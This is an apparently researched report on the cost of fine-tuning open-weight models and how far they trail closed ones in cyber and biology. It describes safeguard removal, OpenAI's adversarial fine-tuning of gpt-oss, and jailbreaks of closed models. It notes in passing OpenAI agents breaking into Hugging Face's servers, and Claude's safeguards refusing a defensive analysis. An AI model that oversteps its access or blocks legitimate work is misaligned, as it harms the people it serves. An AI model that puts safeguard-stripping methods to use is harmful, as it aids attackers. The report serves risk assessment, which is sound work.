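*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study of how well models extract information from texts, trained models on the same tasks using fixed examples, preferences (pairs of answers with the better one marked), and reinforcement learning. All three methods used low-rank updates and H100s. The table compares the chip-hours they took with those for the Cantonese models.

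| Adaptation | Fixed examples | Preferences | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, average per task | 11 | 33 | 160–320 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 8 billion weights | 47 | 14 | 441 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 30 billion weights | 107 | 115 | 1,256 |

Reinforcement learning took 9 to 29 times as many chip-hours as training on fixed examples. Even so, the most expensive run in the table would cost about $2,500 at $2 per chip-hour.

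The two Cantonese models also show the limits of the formula. The larger one uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, so it should need less than half the arithmetic of the smaller one for the same text. But it used nearly three times as many chip-hours in reinforcement learning. Longer attempts and idle chips may both have contributed. The number of operations can therefore be a poor guide to how many chip-hours a mixture-of-experts model needs.

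Cheng and colleagues spent part of that money on reinforcement learning to repair damage from their earlier training on fixed examples. That training had shortened the models' reasoning and lowered their scores, because the team had little Cantonese reasoning to train on. The reinforcement learning recovered most of the lost performance, and the larger model ended up reasoning in Cantonese and scoring 1.2 points below its level before the fixed-example stage. The team had also trained the models on 784 million tokens of extra text to teach them about Hong Kong and its language. This took 103 and 199 chip-hours for the two models on Google's own AI chips, and was cheaper than fixing the reasoning.

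These were narrow adaptations of small models, and developers who want broad improvements in reasoning use far more compute. After releasing their 32-billion-weight model, Ettinger and colleagues continued its reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 H100s. That took about 113,000 chip-hours, or 226,000 dollars at the price they use, and equals 12 percent of the main pretraining run. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek V3. Epoch AI estimates that this used about a fifth as much computation as pretraining the base model. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 10 to 71 percent.

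For the 70-billion-parameter model in the example, a fifth of pretraining would be 1.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 134 years on one H100. An outsider with a single server can therefore run reinforcement learning on a narrow set of tasks, but can't repeat the training that turns a base model into a leading reasoning model. Often they don't need to, because the developer has already released the reasoning model.

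### From one run to a whole project

The cost of the final run excludes failed runs and the search for settings that work. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) describes a project to stop coding models from inventing things when they fill in missing code. A typical run on fixed examples took about an hour on eight H100s, which would cost $16. The whole project, including discarded runs and testing, took about 1,100 H100-hours, or $2,200, and nearly half of that went to evaluation.

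To generate the training data, the project sent about 2.5 million requests to other companies' models, each with around 4,000 tokens of input. At Mistral's price for Large 4, that volume would cost about 7,500 dollars, more than three times the cost of the chips. Data was also the larger expense for Alpaca.

A systematic search can cost much more than this. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) studies how the results of preference training depend on its settings. Its experiments on a model with 14 billion weights took 2,809 H100-hours of training and 614 of evaluation, worth close to 7,000 dollars, not counting jobs that crashed. Because the study was about the settings themselves, it ran many more variations than someone who only wanted one good model would. But Ettinger and colleagues, who were building a product, still trained four versions on fixed examples, each on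 256 H100s for 36 hours. One version cost about 18,000 dollars, and all four cost about 74,000.

Projects therefore cost many times more than their final runs, over a hundred times more in the coding example. A few hundred times the cost of the 8-dollar run is still only a few thousand dollars. The multiplier tends to fall over time because people publish settings that worked and others can start from them.

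## What it costs to remove refusals and to add skill

A few thousand dollars covers most narrow fine-tuning projects, but what a malicious project gets for the money depends on whether it aims to remove refusals or add skill. Removing refusals exposes what the model already knows, so a model that knows little about working with viruses will still give poor advice about them afterward. Adding skill, meaning improving the model's performance on a task, is harder, and the results are less predictable.

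Removing refusals and adding skill are easy to confuse because either can raise the same test score. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI was preparing to release, on long written questions about biological threats. The model scored zero because it declined to answer. After the team retrained it, it scored above human experts, who got about 20 percent. Part of that rise came from new skill and part from answering the questions at all.

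### Removing refusals

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals with little time or computing power. In May 2026, Financial Times journalists removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, their article as reprinted in The Irish Times. They worked with Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety. The altered models they tried answered questions about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

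Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, went further in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report published by WXXI News. He said anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do this at home. That is probably true only of small models. Llama 3.3's 70 billion weights take up 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, and laptops at that price usually have 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory. The Financial Times probably used a better computer, though perhaps still one that a keen hobbyist would own.

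Many of these altered models are already in circulation. WXXI News counted over 6,000 on Hugging Face that people had altered with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The developer of one tool for altering models told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, that users had downloaded those models 13 million times, and that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. All three figures are his own claims. Downloads also overstate the number of users, since one person may download many models or the same one repeatedly, and the 6,000 listings probably include many versions of the same few models. But duplicates alone would not easily explain a tenfold rise in about two years.

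The computing needed was already trivial when people were adapting the first LLaMA in 2023, but the expertise needed has fallen since then. Removing refusals used to take a specialist, and Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that it was now "much easier for the average person". Google told the newspaper that the problem was a known technical challenge for all open models and that it tests its models thoroughly before release, but did not claim that it could prevent people from removing refusals.

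Developers have tried to make safeguards harder to undo, with limited success so far. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a model may withstand thousands of steps of hostile retraining, but those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The press tests showed that the altered models would answer, but not that their answers were right. A fluent, confident answer may still fail in a laboratory, and the journalists had no way to try one out. Removing refusals doesn't seem to make a model much worse. Wallace and colleagues got gpt-oss to refuse almost nothing while keeping its score on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Someone who removes refusals can therefore expect roughly the model that the developer trained, including its gaps.

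### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights and uses about 5 billion of them for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Training it took 2.1 million H100-hours, but it fits on a single H100.

Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make this larger model as capable as possible in biology and cyber offence. Developers had usually tested only the version they were about to publish, which reveals little about what others could turn it into. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

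The team assumed a strong attacker who knows machine learning well, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect specialised training data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing time, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To play this attacker, they continued the model's reinforcement learning with OpenAI's internal system, which few outsiders could match. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from the level of concern and they did not expect a little more training to close the gap.

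OpenAI's yardstick was the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it decides how much protection a model needs. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team compared gpt-oss with two groups of models:

- o3, a strong closed model of OpenAI's that the company had already judged to be below High. For biology they used a version that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get out of a closed model by trickery.
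- Three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. If these were already as capable as the altered gpt-oss, releasing gpt-oss would add little risk.

The team did not fine-tune the three open models, but used prompts to get around their refusals. An attacker who fine-tuned the models would presumably get higher scores, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

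### Results in biology

The main tests were question sets with no laboratory work. The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss did on each of the four tests that the team ran themselves.

| Test | Expert score | Against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | 1 point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
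| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn in the lab and seldom write down. The 80 percent is the score of the experts' most common answers. That is a high score, because a PhD scientist who did better than four-fifths of the others got only 63 percent. Every model in the comparison scored above 63 percent.

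The models did worst at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI gave 19 PhD scientists the test on published protocols, and no model reached their median score of 42 percent. The test on unpublished protocols is harder to cheat on because it uses 52 procedures that were not available online. Scientists wrote out these procedures, which they had used themselves, and described what would happen if someone got a step wrong. Twelve other experts took this test, and the best fifth scored at least 36 percent, which no model matched. The fine-tuned model fell short on troubleshooting even though the team had aimed some of its training at that weakness. gpt-oss handles only text, so it cannot look at a photograph of a failed culture.

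SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, separately tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss with four sets of questions. On average, it beat DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access by about three to five points and came close to o3, according to Wallace and colleagues. According to the model card, however, it was below o3 in overall reliability and depth. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work, too late for SecureBio to include, but OpenAI compared them itself and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

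Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model web access, so the training added less biological skill than the large rise in scores suggests. The team also tried asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer, which did not help.

### Results in cyber offence

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI grades these challenges as high-school, collegiate or professional. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on easier challenges and kept the professional set for the final test. A model got credit for a challenge if it succeeded at least once in twelve attempts. The fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its small lead over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error.

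Wallace and colleagues also tested whether the models could carry out an attack from start to finish on five simulated computer networks, four of them fairly easy. Without help, every model, including o3, scored zero on all five. The team had no human baseline but expected that a security professional could complete all five networks and most of the challenges.

The improvement was so small partly because the original gpt-oss had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access helped in only 4 percent of attempts, and in 74 percent the model did not try to use it. Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, or gave up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work through long tasks, so a little extra training on security did not fix these problems.

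Other approaches did no better. The team tried supervised training, in which the model learns from worked solutions, and scaffolding, which is software around a model that manages its work, here by having it propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither raised gpt-oss's score by more than four points or brought it up to o3's. More attempts would help, but the team estimated that the model would need 367 to solve three-quarters of the professional challenges. That might be practical for someone examining a copy of a program on their own machine, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

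In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used 8 H100-hours of compute, costing less than 36 dollars, to improve an open-weight model with 32 billion weights. The share of high-school challenges it solved rose from 58 percent to above 81 percent.

The two results differ partly because Wei and colleagues used easier challenges and an older model with less training in long tasks. Their largest gains came from using the model differently, including letting it try again after failing, while retraining was less effective at their budget. Their baseline was a single attempt, but OpenAI's already allowed twelve, so it included much of the gain from retrying before any fine-tuning began. Both studies suggest that an attacker with little money would gain more from spending it on running the model than on retraining it. Wei and colleagues add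 that this works best when the attacker can restart from the same point each time, which isn't possible on a system that locks accounts after failed logins.

### How far to trust the result

OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High in both fields, and that releasing gpt-oss would add a little to what open models could do in biology. This contributed to its decision to release the model. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it let outsiders review the method. The reviewers were the researcher Daniel Kang and two organisations, SecureBio and METR, which measures the abilities of AI models. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that they marked as most urgent. The test on unpublished protocols came from this review.

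Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little training material and that it covered only some of the relevant skills. Their scaffolding was also simple, and other researchers have got more out of models with elaborate scaffolding. A patient attacker might therefore do better than Wallace and colleagues did. They also warn that comparing each new open model with the last is not enough, because a series of releases that each add a little could together reach a dangerous level.

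There is no agreed way to tell how close a fine-tuning test comes to the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of assessing open models, but says it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. When a team with excellent resources fails to make a model dangerous, that is good evidence about the methods it tried on that model, but weaker evidence about methods it did not try.

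This evidence also concerns a 2025 model, and newer models have since surpassed all those in the study. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. In spring 2026, Anthropic said its closed model Claude Mythos had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. WXXI News reported that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were also getting good at writing code to exploit such flaws, which 2025 models did poorly.

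Open-weight models have also improved. The reinforcement learning alone for Reflection AI's Beam took roughly 7 million chip-hours, more than three times as many as gpt-oss-120b's entire training, and used faster chips. Beam is very probably stronger than any open model in OpenAI's comparison. Open models have usually trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so those of late 2026 should be well ahead of o3, released in April 2025. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss stayed below o3 is therefore little reassurance about the open models people can download now.

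### What a seven-figure budget buys

The smallest seven-figure budget is a million dollars. An H100 rents for about 2.50 dollars an hour, slightly more than the price in the earlier examples, so the adversary could afford:

1,000,000 ÷ 2.50 = 400,000 H100-hours

Running at 30 percent of their peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, the chips would perform:

400,000 × 3,600 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP

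This is about 100,000 times as much compute as the small fine-tuning run on a 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, but only about one-seventieth of the fine-tuning threshold in California's vetoed bill. It would take 17 days on a thousand H100s, or five and a half months on a hundred.

The figure is an upper limit that Wallace and colleagues assumed for an attacker. They did not publish how much computation their own runs used, which may have been far less.

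A seven-figure budget could be anywhere from 1 million to almost 10 million dollars, and the upper part of that range does not fit the assumption that the attacker has to start from somebody else's model. At the same rental price, the 2.1 million H100-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about 5.3 million dollars. Someone with 8 million dollars could pay for the whole training run, though they would still need the expertise to carry it out. The assumption makes most sense near the bottom of the range, where the budget is about a fifth of what the original training would cost.

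### Does post-training give more for each operation?

Some researchers think that a given amount of computation improves a model far more after pretraining than during it. If they are right, a small amount of computation could have large effects, and counting operations would be a poor way to judge how dangerous a training run is.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring a technique's benefit by how much more pretraining computation would have produced the same improvement on a test. They call this the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with C operations and improved by the technique scores the same as a model pretrained with C′ operations without it, the gain is C′ ÷ C.

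For example, one team raised a model's mathematics score by about 8 points by training a separate model to check each step of its proposed answers. A model with about 200 times the pretraining computation had scored 20 points higher than the smaller model without the checker. If each doubling of pretraining computation adds the same number of points, the checker helped as much as increasing pretraining computation about 8 times (200^(8/20)). Training the checker took only about 0.001 percent as much computation as pretraining, but that figure excludes the well over a thousand hours people spent marking steps as right or wrong.

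Davidson and colleagues did this for more than a dozen techniques, using other researchers' published results. Most helped as much as increasing pretraining compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. The table lists some of the techniques that involved fine-tuning, which usually took little compute.

| What developers trained the model on | Gain on tests | Cost as a share of pretraining |
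|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 times, on facts and arithmetic | 0.1% |
| Carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 times in science, over 67 in hard mathematics | 10% |
| Explanations written by a larger model | About 10 times, on a broad range | 2.5% |
| Coding puzzles that the model itself wrote and solved | Over 22 times, on one coding test | 0.04% |
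| Following instructions and matching human preferences | Over 3,900 times in human ratings, none on many language tests | 0.3% |

The measure can give strange results. The huge figure in the last row comes from judges rating the quality that the training aimed to improve, and on many ordinary tests the model got no better. Gains can also look enormous on a particular test because extra pretraining hardly helps there. One of Davidson and colleagues' methods estimated that, for hard mathematics, training on the cleaned scientific papers and taking a vote among many answers were together worth a 1.2-million-fold increase in pretraining computation. They considered some of these estimates implausible.

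They also noted that researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best, and that most gains are narrow. They suspected that combining techniques brings diminishing returns, because multiplying the individual gains soon gives implausibly large totals, but they did not have the data to check.

Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers made a similar argument in 2025 about reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that teaches models to work through problems at length. They compared GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science and from 50 to 95 percent on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the computation of GPT-4o's pretraining, and using that computation for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. OpenAI has not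 published the amounts of computation, so these are Epoch AI's best guesses. Part of the improvement also came from letting o1 think for longer when it answers, which takes more computation each time someone uses it.

Both arguments accurately describe what developers gained when they first used these methods. They don't show that more training will help as much when a model has already had it, and most outsiders in 2026 are starting from such a model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved greatly at mathematics using about a fifth as much computation as pretraining, but it started from a model without reasoning training. The attacker in OpenAI's study could also have used about a fifth of the original training computation, but started from a model that OpenAI had already put through extensive reinforcement learning. The extra training improved cyber offence by too little to distinguish from noise.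 The comparison is rough, because the tasks were different and OpenAI may have used much less computation than the assumed budget, but it is consistent with diminishing returns.

Beam kept improving throughout its reinforcement learning, which seems to point the other way. But that stage took about 18 times the chip-hours that a million dollars buys at H100 prices, and Reflection was improving the model in general rather than in one narrow field. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the computation developers used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. Growth that fast could not last long, but it suggests that developers expected more of this training to keep improving their models.

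The evidence since 2023 therefore supports a narrower claim than Davidson and colleagues' figures might suggest. Post-training greatly improves a strong base model that has had little of it, and it keeps producing gains for a developer with many chips and a wide range of tasks. An outsider who spends a million dollars on a well-trained open model should expect much smaller gains, though the downloaded model already includes the gains from the developer's own post-training.

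It is less clear whether a lack of chips holds the outsider back. Wallace and colleagues blamed their limited results partly on the small amount and variety of their specialised material, which takes experts to produce. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether the difficulty of obtaining training data is a real barrier to misuse. If it is, an attacker would gain little from using more chips with the same material. An attacker with a large private collection of laboratory records or working exploits might, even with a smaller budget, do better than OpenAI did.

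New techniques could also change the result. Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers treat any measurement of a model's dangerous abilities as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to improve the model, and add protections before the measured abilities reach a level that worries them. OpenAI's test covered the methods it had in August 2025. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and anyone who kept a copy can apply later methods to it.

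## How dangerous adapted open models are

The danger from open models in late 2026 depends on how far they lag behind closed models in capability, and on how much harm people can do with a model that scores well on tests. Several teams measured the lag in 2026, but much less is known about the harm.

### The gap in general ability

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Epoch compared the models on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day in the period, it took the strongest open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the index many times on randomly redrawn benchmark results, and counted the two models as level if the open one scored higher in at least 5 percent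 of the recalculations.

This rule is generous because an open model can count as level even when it is probably weaker. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the gap grew to six months. The gap seems longer still when measured in points. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Epoch AI also gives reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But the post also notes that private tests may overstate the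 gap, because testers often reach Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded copy.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, avoided that problem in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. It then used a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, based on which models solve which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so a 50 percent chance would become about 91 percent.

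CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Its scores on individual tests, in percent, were much more uneven:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
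| Hard capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing real software bugs (public test) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The gap nearly vanishes on the public science test, where every model scores above 90 percent, but it is wide on the private programming test and on exploits. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

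SaferAI, a French nonprofit, also evaluated GLM-5.2. The Next Web covered the evaluation under the headline *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI placed the model further behind the frontier than the headline suggests, but its results better support the headline's claim about safety. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological requests more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on misuse because it tested only what people could get by prompting.

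People without a server full of chips have to wait longer for frontier-level models they can run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less.

### The gap in cyber offence

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two kinds of cyber test for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). One was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill at one of four levels, from a technically minded beginner to an expert with over ten years of experience. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a model five months older.

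The other kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's main example has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it. On this range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best of its time.

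The gap was four to seven months, down from the six to ten that AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI puts less weight on the cyber ranges because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly. CAISI did not retrain GLM-5.2 either, so both measured the models as released rather than what someone could adapt them into. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that the difference may be small in cyber offence.

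The open models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a full attempt on the range cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The lower cost matters because attackers with small budgets gain more from repeated attempts than from retraining.

Two stronger open models followed within weeks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the two institutes ran jointly on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. In the same simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI took this to mean that it could attack small, badly defended company networks on its own, if told to and given a way in. However,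 the simulated network has no defenders, does not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and was built so that the attack can be completed.

On the Chrome exploits, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. On average, the most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai was concerned enough about the model's capabilities to delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 therefore gets a model that its developer has already trained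 for cyber tasks.

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But in October, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on a cyber index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the index as a combination of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, so the index is a better guide to how dangerous the model is.

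If Epoch AI counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model roughly matches the frontier of January or February. That was before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. AISI warned in July that its estimate of the gap between open models and the frontier did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

### What high scores are worth in a laboratory

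None of these gaps measures danger in biology. AISI says that readers cannot draw conclusions about other fields from its cyber results, and CAISI's biology test scored whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. Models clearly know a lot of biology. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models had passed its baseline of PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and now exceeded it by up to 60 percent.

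The best evidence on whether that knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work is a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of virology-related laboratory tasks with either mid-2025 AI models or ordinary internet access. The main outcome was finishing the core tasks, which 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet group did.

Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A trial with so few successes can rule out a very large effect but not a substantial one. A standard 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the AI group, so the data are compatible with AI nearly doubling the success rate. The AI group also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, although chance could explain that too.

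People who think the biological danger is exaggerated can fairly cite this trial. Models that beat experts on written questions did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, which agrees with the finding that gpt-oss was weakest at working out why an experiment had failed. But the trial is poor evidence about late 2026. GLM-5.2 is roughly as capable as a closed model from December 2025, so anyone can now download something better than what the participants probably used. The trial also tested only novices, and someone with a few years of training might get more out of the same model. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so the most important question about biology has no direct answer.

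### Recorded misuse

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News, the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open model on their own hardware, there would probably have been no disclosure. A ban also doesn't prevent someone from switching to an open model, which would be about half a year behind, according to recent estimates.

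Most of the other recorded cases also involve popular closed products. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, identified 30 cases in which AI may have assisted terrorist plots, with more than 70 deaths. One was the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The group behind it had researched explosives with both ChatGPT and YouTube, so it is hard to say what the AI contributed.

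*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They described using the major commercial AI systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and learn to arm drones. Their own accounts are better evidence of what people did with the models than of how much the models improved the results.

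In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published tests of more than 130 models on hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make, described in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Open and closed models refused about equally well, and three in five models failed overall. Every model with its safeguards removed failed. Removing the safeguards from one small Llama model cut its safety score from 97 out of 100 to about 3. Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism looked for terrorists or extremists using such models and, apart from one extremist chatbot, found no evidence of it.

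The lack of recorded cases may mean that terrorists prefer ChatGPT, which is free, runs on a phone and will often answer a disguised question, or that some of them use open models and nobody notices. Both are probably true to some extent, and the available evidence can't show how much each contributes. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence about open models than about closed ones, whose owners can monitor use.

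### Marginal risk and its critics

People who favour releasing weights usually argue from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. On this view, withholding a model is pointless if people could easily find the same information elsewhere. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning in releasing gpt-oss, because some Chinese open models already performed about as well in biology.

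Some terrorism researchers doubt that generative AI poses much risk for fine-tuning to increase. The June 2026 article *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* finds limited evidence that generative AI tools significantly improve what terrorists can do, and argues that terrorists have historically chosen cheap, reliable and adaptable technology over anything sophisticated. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Washington think tank CSIS expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

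Small increases in risk can add up to harm, and this is where the marginal-risk argument is weakest. Results on the cyber range are an example of the small steps that Wallace and colleagues warned about. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 in June, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 in July. A model that reached step 22 would look like a modest advance on Kimi K3, and one that reached step 27 would look like a modest advance on that model. If developers compare each model only with the previous one, no single release will appear to add much risk, even if the total increase is large.

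The result also depends on what people count as already available. If a closed model has a dangerous skill but its owner screens requests and bans abusers, an open model with the same skill adds a lot of risk, even though the capability already existed. If anyone can get the same help from the closed model, the open one adds very little. The safeguards on closed models currently look rather weak. On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them, according to Homeland Security News Wire. This makes open release look less harmful by comparison, but if companies fix their safeguards, the marginal risk of the open models already in circulation will go up.

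Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting access to closed models with strong cyber skills no longer serves a purpose because freely available models have nearly caught up. That conclusion is premature, given the measurements from AISI and Epoch AI. Access limits still give defenders about half a year of extra time, and the value of that time depends on how they use it.

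Open models help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to open models to investigate because Claude's safeguards had misclassified the company's analysis of the attack as an attack. More than 70 companies cited the needs of defenders in a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. In The Next Web's report, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stopped one attack could fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

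### Why cyber and biology differ

A lag of a few months between closed and open models helps cyber defenders because software can be repaired. Defenders with the best closed models can find and fix flaws in their own systems before open models can find the same ones. AISI therefore describes the gap as a preparation period, and the shorter it gets, the fewer flaws defenders can fix.

Anyone who reads a security fix can work out what was broken. Firefox's developers work in public, so a fix can appear in the published code before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly 1,000 dollars each. Skilled people could do this before, but few could do it for that price. Organisations that take weeks to install updates are more exposed than Firefox users, who get theirs automatically.

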